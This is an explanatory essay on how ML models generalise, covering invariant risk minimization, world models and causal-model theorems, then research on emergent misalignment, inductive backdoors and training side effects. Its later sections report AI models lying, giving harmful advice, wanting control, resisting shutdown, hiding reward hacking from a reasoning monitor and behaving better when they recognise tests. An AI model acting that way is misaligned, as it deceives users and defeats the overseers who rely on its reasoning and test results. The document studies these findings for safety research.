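*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces its method with a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most of its cow pictures show green pastures and most of its camel pictures show deserts, so it learns to go by the background and fails on cows at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, each with as many cows as camels. In the first, 80% of the cows have grass behind them and 80% of the camels have sand. In the second, both figures are 90%. A green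 background then means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, while the animal's shape means the same thing in both. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together, which removes this evidence that shape is the more stable cue.

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns them into a prediction. If R<sup>e</sup> is the average error in environment e, the objective is to choose Φ and w to

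minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> R<sup>e</sup>(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier to use with Φ in every training environment

A representation of the background breaks this condition, because the best way to use it differs between the countries. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version uses a penalty:

minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> [R<sup>e</sup>(Φ) + λ‖∇<sub>w</sub>R<sup>e</sup>(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

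Here Φ gives the prediction itself and w only rescales it. The gradient is zero when slightly rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets how much invariance matters compared with accuracy.

A small example from the same paper shows what ordinary training gets wrong. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ is random with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
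- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one where σ² is 20. When X₁ is used alone, its weight is 1 in both environments. But in the first environment, the average squared error is 10 with X₁ alone and only about 0.9 with both variables, so ordinary training produces a predictor that relies heavily on X₂. That predictor fails if someone sets X₂ to a million, because changing X₂ has no effect on Y.

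The method can only work if the misleading correlations vary between environments. If grass were behind 80% of the cows in both countries, the method would treat the background as invariant. Data from ten hospitals that all gave asthma patients intensive care would likewise support the asthma rule. The number of environments also matters. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues show that each environment adds only one equation that the weights must satisfy, so with two environments and a hundred features, a great many predictors count as invariant.

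Later work found these limits to be serious. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that even in a simple linear setting, IRM can fail unless there are more environments than spurious features. With non-linear features, it can fail badly when the new data are very different from the training data, the situation it was meant for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as IRM and its competitors on standard image tests. Arjovsky had already written in his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), that the problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the task, and that no method suits every task.

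### A model that predicts orbits

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets didn't move.

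The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task, which was to output the gravitational force on a planet. A small dataset is compatible with many rules, so how a model extends it shows which rules the model favours. A model that had organised orbits by mass and distance should find force easy, because force is a simple function of the two:

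F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

In the first test, they gave the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In the second, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, on each of five samples of its predictions and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

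The task was possible even with so little data, since a very simple method led to Newton's law in all five samples. That method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it copied from the most similar cases it had seen. The complexity of the solar systems doesn't explain the failure either, since a model trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses still gave the wrong law, F ∝ m₁/e<sup>r</sup>.

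Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that models trained on lists of moves learn only enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, which is all they need to predict moves. These models almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to output the whole board, the models often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

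### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it might itself cause a failure seen afterwards. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of extracting forces from the model, using solar systems outside its training range. Forces from a linear probe on the unchanged model had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so force was easier to read from the model than from its input.

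They also found that fine-tuning had weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That is a good explanation for the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it is less convincing for the five nonsense formulas, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing that experiment's stars from a wide range of masses.

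Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was beforehand. In a supernova simulation, Internò and colleagues found that none of their models predicted the explosion well and linear probes recovered almost nothing about its energy. Full fine-tuning still reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the model learned the answer during fine-tuning.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original model failed and attribute the failure to how it represented positions. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no initial information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear probe recovered positions from the token embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

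They then trained new models on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers as coordinates and adding some noise to make the predictions stable. What these models encoded depended on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian models predicted orbits more accurately, so selecting for accuracy would have favored the models further from Newton's law. The Keplerian rule is also correct as long as nothing disturbs the planet. But if an asteroid knocked the planet onto a new path, an ellipse fitted to a hundred earlier positions would be wrong, while a Newtonian model could predict correctly again once it had two positions from the new path.

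Both replies rely on probes, so neither shows that a model uses its information about force. A better test would be to change the encoded force inside the model and check whether the predicted path changes according to Newton's law. Until someone does this, the original result shows that near-perfect prediction is poor evidence that a model has found the underlying law, though it doesn't show that the model lacked it.

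### What coping with change requires

Shortcuts fail under some changes in the world, so a system that copes with enough changes can't be relying on them. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their setting, an agent observes some facts about its environment and makes one decision, whose result has a value, called utility. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible.

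The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as giving everyone asthma. They can also be mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability p and another otherwise. By the theorem, if an agent's regret is at most δ under *every* such mixture, its decisions alone are enough to work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. If δ is 0, the model is exact. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

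An invented hospital example shows how decisions can reveal a cause. An agent has to choose one policy for a whole ward, without seeing any patient's notes. Admitting a patient is worth 8 if the illness is severe and −2 if it is mild, and sending the patient home is worth 0. Let q be the unknown probability that the illness is severe in someone who is given asthma. We tell the agent that with probability p every patient has been given asthma, and that otherwise every case has been made mild. The average value of admitting is then

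p[8q − 2(1 − q)] − 2(1 − p) = 10pq − 2

The best decision changes from "send home" to "admit" when p = 0.2/q. If the agent switches at p = 0.5, then q must be 0.4. We have learned the effect of asthma on severity just by watching the agent's choices. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole causal model.

The theorem has several premises:

- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, since coping with unannounced changes is at least as hard.
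- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. This is true of most prediction tasks but not of a robot moving objects. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequences of decisions that do have such effects.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all.
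- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which a variable affects the utility but never its average.

The theorem's strongest requirement by far is that the model do well under every mixture of local interventions. The pneumonia model could predict perfectly for new patients from the same hospital, but that test involves no intervention. The theorem would apply only if the model also gave good answers when told that asthma patients now receive ordinary care, and after every other local change. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but they don't say how much. Someone whose model did well on five new datasets therefore can't cite the theorem as proof that the model has learned the causes. The orbit model had to predict only one broad family of solar systems, so its failure to find Newton's law doesn't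 contradict the theorem.

"Learned" here means only that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model, so an enormous table listing the right response to every change would qualify. The theorem doesn't show where a network stores this information, or that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine the direction of a causal effect, as the hospital's records didn't for asthma under ordinary care, no training method can determine it without further assumptions.

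### Agents that can pursue many goals

The follow-up, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. One can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

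√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 100 steps. An agent that is competent at long-term goals therefore needs an accurate model of what its actions do. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model, and its choices may carry no information about these probabilities.

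Much as in the hospital example, the method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and infer from its decision which goal it is more likely to achieve. Richens and colleagues tried this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

Real agents are unlikely to be competent at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that a worst-case guarantee can depend on a single transition the agent knows poorly, even one it rarely needs. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random.

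An agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new environments. Suppose an agent in a hospital can predict how each of its actions will change a patient's temperature and heart rate. It can use these predictions to pursue any goal involving the two, without knowing whether temperature affects heart rate at any given moment or the other way round. If the hospital introduces a drug that acts directly on temperature, the agent needs to know which affects the other.

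## Regularities that run from training data to behaviour

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team found this by accident and called it "emergent misalignment". Other researchers have since reproduced the effect many times and proposed several rules to explain it, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still called it an open question why such narrow data generalises so broadly.

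### One experiment and two controls

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer had a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and that the answer didn't mention. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers asked it open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for *Conditional misalignment*, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions and used GPT-4o to judge whether each was coherent and whether it was misaligned.

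Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. The first paired the same user requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. This rules out the explanation that any further training on a few thousand coding examples weakens a model's good behaviour.

The second control kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models also passed the original test. They had learned to produce the same code, so the code alone can't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code, which it lacks when the user hasn't asked for it.

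That interpretation is plausible, but the lesson control is less clear-cut than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same lesson data, then reworded the test questions to mention preparing materials for a class. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wording and almost never with the plain questions. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with either wording. For GPT-4o trained on the lesson data, however, the rate with the class wording was only 0.3%. The lesson framing therefore prevents harmful answers to ordinary questions in both models, but in GPT-4.1 it seems to have confined the effect to certain prompts instead of preventing it.

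### Harmful answers that ordinary questions miss

The same thing happens with other supposed cures. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and separately made a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. They asked the trained models each question in its usual form and in a form that resembled the harmful part of the training data.

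| Model and training data | Usual questions | Questions resembling the harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% on one question |

For the first two models, the only resemblance was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. For the third, "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip".

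The regularity "insecure code makes models harmful, unless ordinary data dilutes it" would be wrong about the exception. Making ordinary conversation one tenth of the training data was enough to hide the effect on the usual questions, but the models still misbehaved when they had to answer with a Python string. The remaining misbehaviour was still broad, because it appeared on questions unrelated to software security, such as how to make money.

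Training on harmless data *afterwards* has given more mixed results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces a similarly fast recovery largely to the lengths of the training answers. Once the researchers equalised the lengths while keeping the meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on up to 10,000 harmless examples, and the rate under the Python instruction was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the instruction.

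### How strong the effect is in different models

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication in which training GPT-4o on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on a general alignment test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and 23.1 on a deception test. An earlier study had found no effect in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The replication also covered open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, each trained from two random seeds, and some showed a significant effect with only one seed.

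Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change. Part of this correlation may arise only because a higher score can fall further.

Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changes the rate substantially, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

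### A persona that researchers can turn up and down

The OpenAI team proposed that models learn many characters, including nasty ones, from their original training text. They suggested that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a nasty character, because this makes the bad answers more likely, and that the character then shows up in the model's answers to all kinds of questions.

To test this, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected the 1,000 most promising features. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether this caused misalignment, and subtracted it from misaligned models' activations to see whether this removed the misalignment. They limited the strength of these changes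 so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. The most effective feature was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Subtracting this direction gives better evidence that fine-tuning works through it than adding it does. But the team chose the ten features it studied most closely because those features steered misalignment best, so their success at steering is partly a result of that selection.

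A more independent test came from datasets with different shares of bad answers. The persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the data was bad, although the models still scored 0% on the team's misalignment test. The team took this as an early warning of trouble at higher shares. But the 5% models may already have been misaligned in a way the test missed. Dubiński and colleagues later found that a mixture with only 5% insecure code does produce misaligned answers under the Python instruction. The two teams diluted the insecure code with different material, so the comparison is only suggestive.

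The persona account leaves much unexplained. Models trained on insecure code more often talk about wanting control, while models trained on bad advice more often give users harmful advice, and no single feature reproduces either pattern. The OpenAI team said it had only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations.

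In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. It is hard to see why a toxic character would be especially likely to have these unpopular tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the answers, but this explanation is close to circular because it risks inferring that the answers looked malign from the fact that they caused misalignment.

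### Whether the broad change is the easier one

Even if a nasty character makes insecure code more likely, that doesn't explain why training changes more than the model's code. One proposed explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* attributes to a 2026 study, is that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task.

A made-up example shows what "easier" could mean. Let g be the size of a general change to the model's weights and n the size of a change that affects only code. Suppose the probability of insecure code depends on 3g + n, which training must raise from 0 to 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each quantity in proportion to its effect, so g grows three times as fast as n. Training ends at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1, and the general change accounts for nine tenths of the rise. A purely narrow solution, with g = 0 and n = 1, fits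 the data equally well but is about three times as far from the starting point.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such alternative solutions by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no convincing example of a run that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the proposal, but varying the schedule is a fairly weak way to find a solution that training does not favour.

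The 3 in the example remains unexplained. It is unclear why a general change should have more influence on insecure code than a specific one, and why this happens in GPT-4o but apparently not in Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This suggests that the pattern of generalisation depends heavily on what the model had already learned, but it doesn't yet provide a rule that someone could apply to a new dataset.

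### Prompts that weaken the effect during training

Tan and colleagues found that asking a model for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can reduce that trait afterwards. They put a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, before every training example, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They fine-tuned the model as usual, then tested it without the prompt. This "inoculation" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

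Their explanation is that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model less. This is reasonable given the mathematics of training. If the model assigns probability p to the next token of a training answer, training pushes up that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If the prompt raises p from 0.02 to 0.8, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.2.

Two experiments support the idea that the prompt's meaning matters. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the error did not. In the other experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". A prompt that relied on one of these associations could inoculate the model only after that training.

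The same account explains the lesson control, since a request for insecure code makes insecure code unsurprising. It doesn't explain which prompts bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could make it broadly misaligned, and called such results mysterious. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated models with harmless-looking prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

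*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives a partial rule for which prompts revive the inoculated behaviour. The closer a prompt's activations are to those of the inoculation prompt, the more strongly it revives the behaviour. Similarity in activations predicts this strength better than similarity in text. A developer could use the rule to choose which prompts to test, but it doesn't explain why a prompt describing an honest assistant produces activations close to those for an evil one.

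### Old bird names, and whether anyone could have predicted them

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported further experiments in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. Models trained on outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. In another experiment, the team trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 harmless questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, for example by naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 answers used an unusual format. The model normally behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned.

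These results are a good test of the accounts above, because nobody designed those accounts to explain bird names. The persona account partly fits the results. If fine-tuning strengthens whichever character makes the training answers likely, that character doesn't have to be evil, and a Victorian is a reasonable candidate for someone who uses old bird names. But so is a present-day historian of ornithology, or a person reading aloud from an old book. The account doesn't predict which of these characters training will strengthen, or whether the model will learn some old names and change in no other way. The idea that general solutions are easier has the same gap, since "general" could mean any of these outcomes. Someone using the current accounts could have predicted a surprising result, and perhaps what sort, but could hardly have predicted this particular one.

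In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could predict behaviour from training data. They searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting as if it were the nineteenth century, and found 6,575 such sets. They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the data and choose which of the eight behaviours it caused. The analysis covers 168 guesses by 21 people about 64 datasets.

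| | Named a behaviour that the data caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| A frontier language model | 86% | 57% |

The first column has a high chance level because most datasets caused several behaviours. It also overstates the language model's foresight, because when the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers did. The second column measures foresight better, and the model still did far better than the people on it.

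The researchers' poor result may understate how well people can predict the effects of training in general. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets that would fool automated judges, so the sample consists of hard cases. But the researchers had a list of eight options, which is much more help than a developer would have.

Many of the effects carry over to other models. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion weights to find their datasets, and 72% of the datasets had the intended effect in all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion weights. The share was 53% for datasets whose effect none of three automated judges had guessed.

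### An accidental experiment at Google

All of these researchers chose their data, and most had a control. Developers often learn about side effects under less controlled conditions. For example, Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of training data on business skills had made the model more dishonest.

Google's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google monitors this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning during a training run. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. A model can avoid such a penalty by not reward hacking, or just by not writing about it.

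Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small existing run that was not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the features of solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

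The 61% refers to vocabulary, not to a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model admitted to. If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, from 89 to about 80.

In a single training run that penalised what a model wrote, the model's written reasoning became a worse guide to its behaviour. This shows that such a change is possible, but not how often it would happen, or how large it would be in a bigger model or with another random seed. The run alone also can't show that the penalty caused the change, because a model may take more shortcuts, and write less about them, simply as it gets better at earning reward.

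Google had a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. Words about shortcuts stayed roughly as frequent throughout that run, which is decent evidence that the penalty changed the wording. Showing that the penalty made the model hide its shortcuts would require the same comparison for the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them, preferably with more than one run of each kind. Google's stated policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

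### What it costs to test such a claim

Each test of a claim about training data requires retraining a model more than once, because results vary with the random seed. With the small sets of about 150 examples that Ye and colleagues used, retraining takes so little compute that it can be done thousands of times. Nobody could do this for the full training of a large commercial model.

The random seed used in training can change the result completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculation failed in one of them. When they tested the other nine with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Ye and colleagues also report that some of their datasets did not produce the same side effect when they retrained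 models on them.

Figures from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) give an idea of how many runs a modest claim requires. After 180 training steps on insecure code, models from three seeds gave misaligned answers 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% of the time. The standard deviation is about 1.26 percentage points. The difference between the averages of two groups of n runs then has a standard error of

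1.26 × √(2/n)

For an effect of one point to be twice the standard error, n has to be 13, which means 26 training runs in all. Asking each model more questions would reduce the spread from sampling answers, but not the spread from the seeds.

The same experiment included the lesson data, and the three models trained on it scored 6.25%, 7.25% and 4.5%. Each scored higher than all three insecure-code models, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found. This is a further reason to doubt that the lesson control works in every model, but it is too little evidence to conclude that the lesson makes things worse. If the two datasets had the same effect, all three lesson models would still score higher by chance once in 20 experiments, and the intervals around the individual rates are wide.

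### Estimating the influence of training examples

Because retraining is so expensive, researchers try to calculate what would happen if the training data had been slightly different. One of the search methods that Ye and colleagues used contains a simple version. Let Φ measure how much more probable a model finds answers that show some behaviour than neutral answers. In a single training step of size η, example i has weight w<sub>i</sub> and loss L<sub>i</sub>. Then

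influence of example i = dΦ/dw<sub>i</sub> = −η ∇Φ · ∇L<sub>i</sub>

where the gradient of Φ is the one after the step. The influence is positive if the change that makes the model better at example i also makes the behaviour more likely. One calculation covers all the examples at once, with no need to train a model without each of them.

Ye and colleagues rewarded a language model for writing examples with a high influence of this kind. They then tested the influence estimates by fine-tuning models on the results, and kept the datasets that produced the behaviour. They also tried a method that selects existing examples to which a model assigns a higher probability when it is told to have a certain trait. This method produced one dataset for each of the eight behaviours, and only four passed the final checks, though its inventors had designed it mainly for a different type of training data.

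Biderman and colleagues point out that influence estimates can measure two effects that are easy to confuse. The first is how leaving out an example would change the model on average if someone shuffled the data and trained again. The second is how much the example affected one particular model in the run that produced it. Data that a model sees late in training has more influence on it, so an example that happened to come last could have a large effect in that run but very little on average. A developer deciding what to remove before the next run needs to know the average effect, while someone investigating a model already in use needs to know the effect on that model.

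Adding up the influences of single examples can also mispredict the effect of a large group. When Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o, with the Python instruction, what it would wish for, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share grew further. Additional seeds confirmed this pattern, which a fixed positive influence per example could not produce.

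Even a correct estimate identifies only the influential examples, not which of their features matter. The lesson data had the same insecure answers as the original data, and only the users' requests differed. A list of the most influential examples wouldn't have shown that the missing request for insecure code was important. Betley and colleagues learned this by rewriting the requests and training the model again.

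## When to rely on a regularity that is only partly understood

Developers can seldom wait for an explanation of a model's behaviour before choosing training data for the next run or deciding whether to release the model. Researchers disagree about whether a finding that works in practice also needs evidence about the mechanism behind it.

### Two arguments about practical success

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for judging findings by what people can do with them.

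1. Researchers easily fool themselves about how well they understand a model.
2. Complete reverse-engineering of large models is still far out of reach, partly because backup components confuse the results of interventions.
3. Partial understanding has already been enough for useful work.
4. A "proxy task", a practical task with an objective result that stands in for the real goal, shows whether research is making progress. It is a good one if success would really make researchers more confident about the goal.

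They conclude that researchers should judge all findings by such tasks, including those from attempts at complete reverse-engineering.

The first premise comes from the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team measured progress by how sparsely and accurately the autoencoders re-expressed a model's activations, but these scores were a poor guide to what the autoencoders were useful for. The team learned more by testing whether classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, as they had predicted, and found that the prediction was mostly false.

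This position still allows for explanation, because a proxy task can be to make a risky prediction from a hypothesis about a mechanism and check it. Nanda and colleagues also warn against optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only flags when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a poor test and still miss strategic deception.

Joshi and colleagues reply with an argument about what such success can show.

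1. A proxy task matters because of a goal beyond it.
2. Different internal mechanisms can lead to the same success on the proxy and to different results beyond it.
3. Success on the proxy therefore supports a conclusion about the goal only if the evidence rules out mechanisms that would pass the proxy and fail at the goal.

Both sides cite the autoencoder classifiers. Joshi and colleagues blame the classifiers' failure on training data that did not determine which features would carry over. But researchers discovered the failure without a theorem about identifiability, by testing the classifiers on new data as the pragmatists recommend.

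The reply is reasonable if "rules out" means making the relevant rivals unlikely enough for the decision at hand, but too strong if it means proof, since nobody can exclude every possible rival. Joshi and colleagues accept that unexplained success may be enough for exploration. The two positions differ most when nobody can test the goal directly. A company can check whether steering makes a model polite in French by trying it on French prompts. Nanda and colleagues mostly want methods that will work on future models, which can't be tested yet, so they need some reason to expect that today's success will last.

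### Steering a model that recognises tests

One of the pragmatists' main examples is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for this "evaluation awareness" by comparing activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

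Pragmatists see this as a clear success, because a broken test became informative again although nobody fully understood what the subtraction did. The reply by Joshi and colleagues, applied here, is to ask what else could have raised the rate. The subtraction may have stopped the model from treating the situation as a test, in which case 8% is closer to the rate in real use. Or it may have damaged the model's judgement, so that even a model with no hidden faults would have misbehaved. It could also have weakened a general caution that the model would still have in real use. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is difficult to tell the intended effect from side effects.

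A test that changes the prompt rather than the activations avoids some of this difficulty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The task was designed to tempt models into cheating. With the added line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is direct evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change what it does.

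However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The models' interpretations of what the test measured helped to explain the gap. Developers therefore can't assume that models always behave better in tests than in production.

Anthropic was right to distrust the 0% in any case, because the model had recognised the tests. The steering result also justified further investigation, since a false alarm would have wasted only some researchers' time. Telling customers that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves 8% of the time would require much more evidence. Someone would have to show that the subtraction had no important side effects and that the test scenarios resemble what customers do.

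### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors have often relied on treatments they couldn't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. Psychiatrists still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation of how it works.

A convincing mechanism can still lead to a wrong prediction. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the irregular beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose full results for these drugs were published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

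Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Each kind of evidence compensates for a weakness in the other. A difference between groups may come from bias or chance, and a real mechanism may make no overall difference because another one cancels it.

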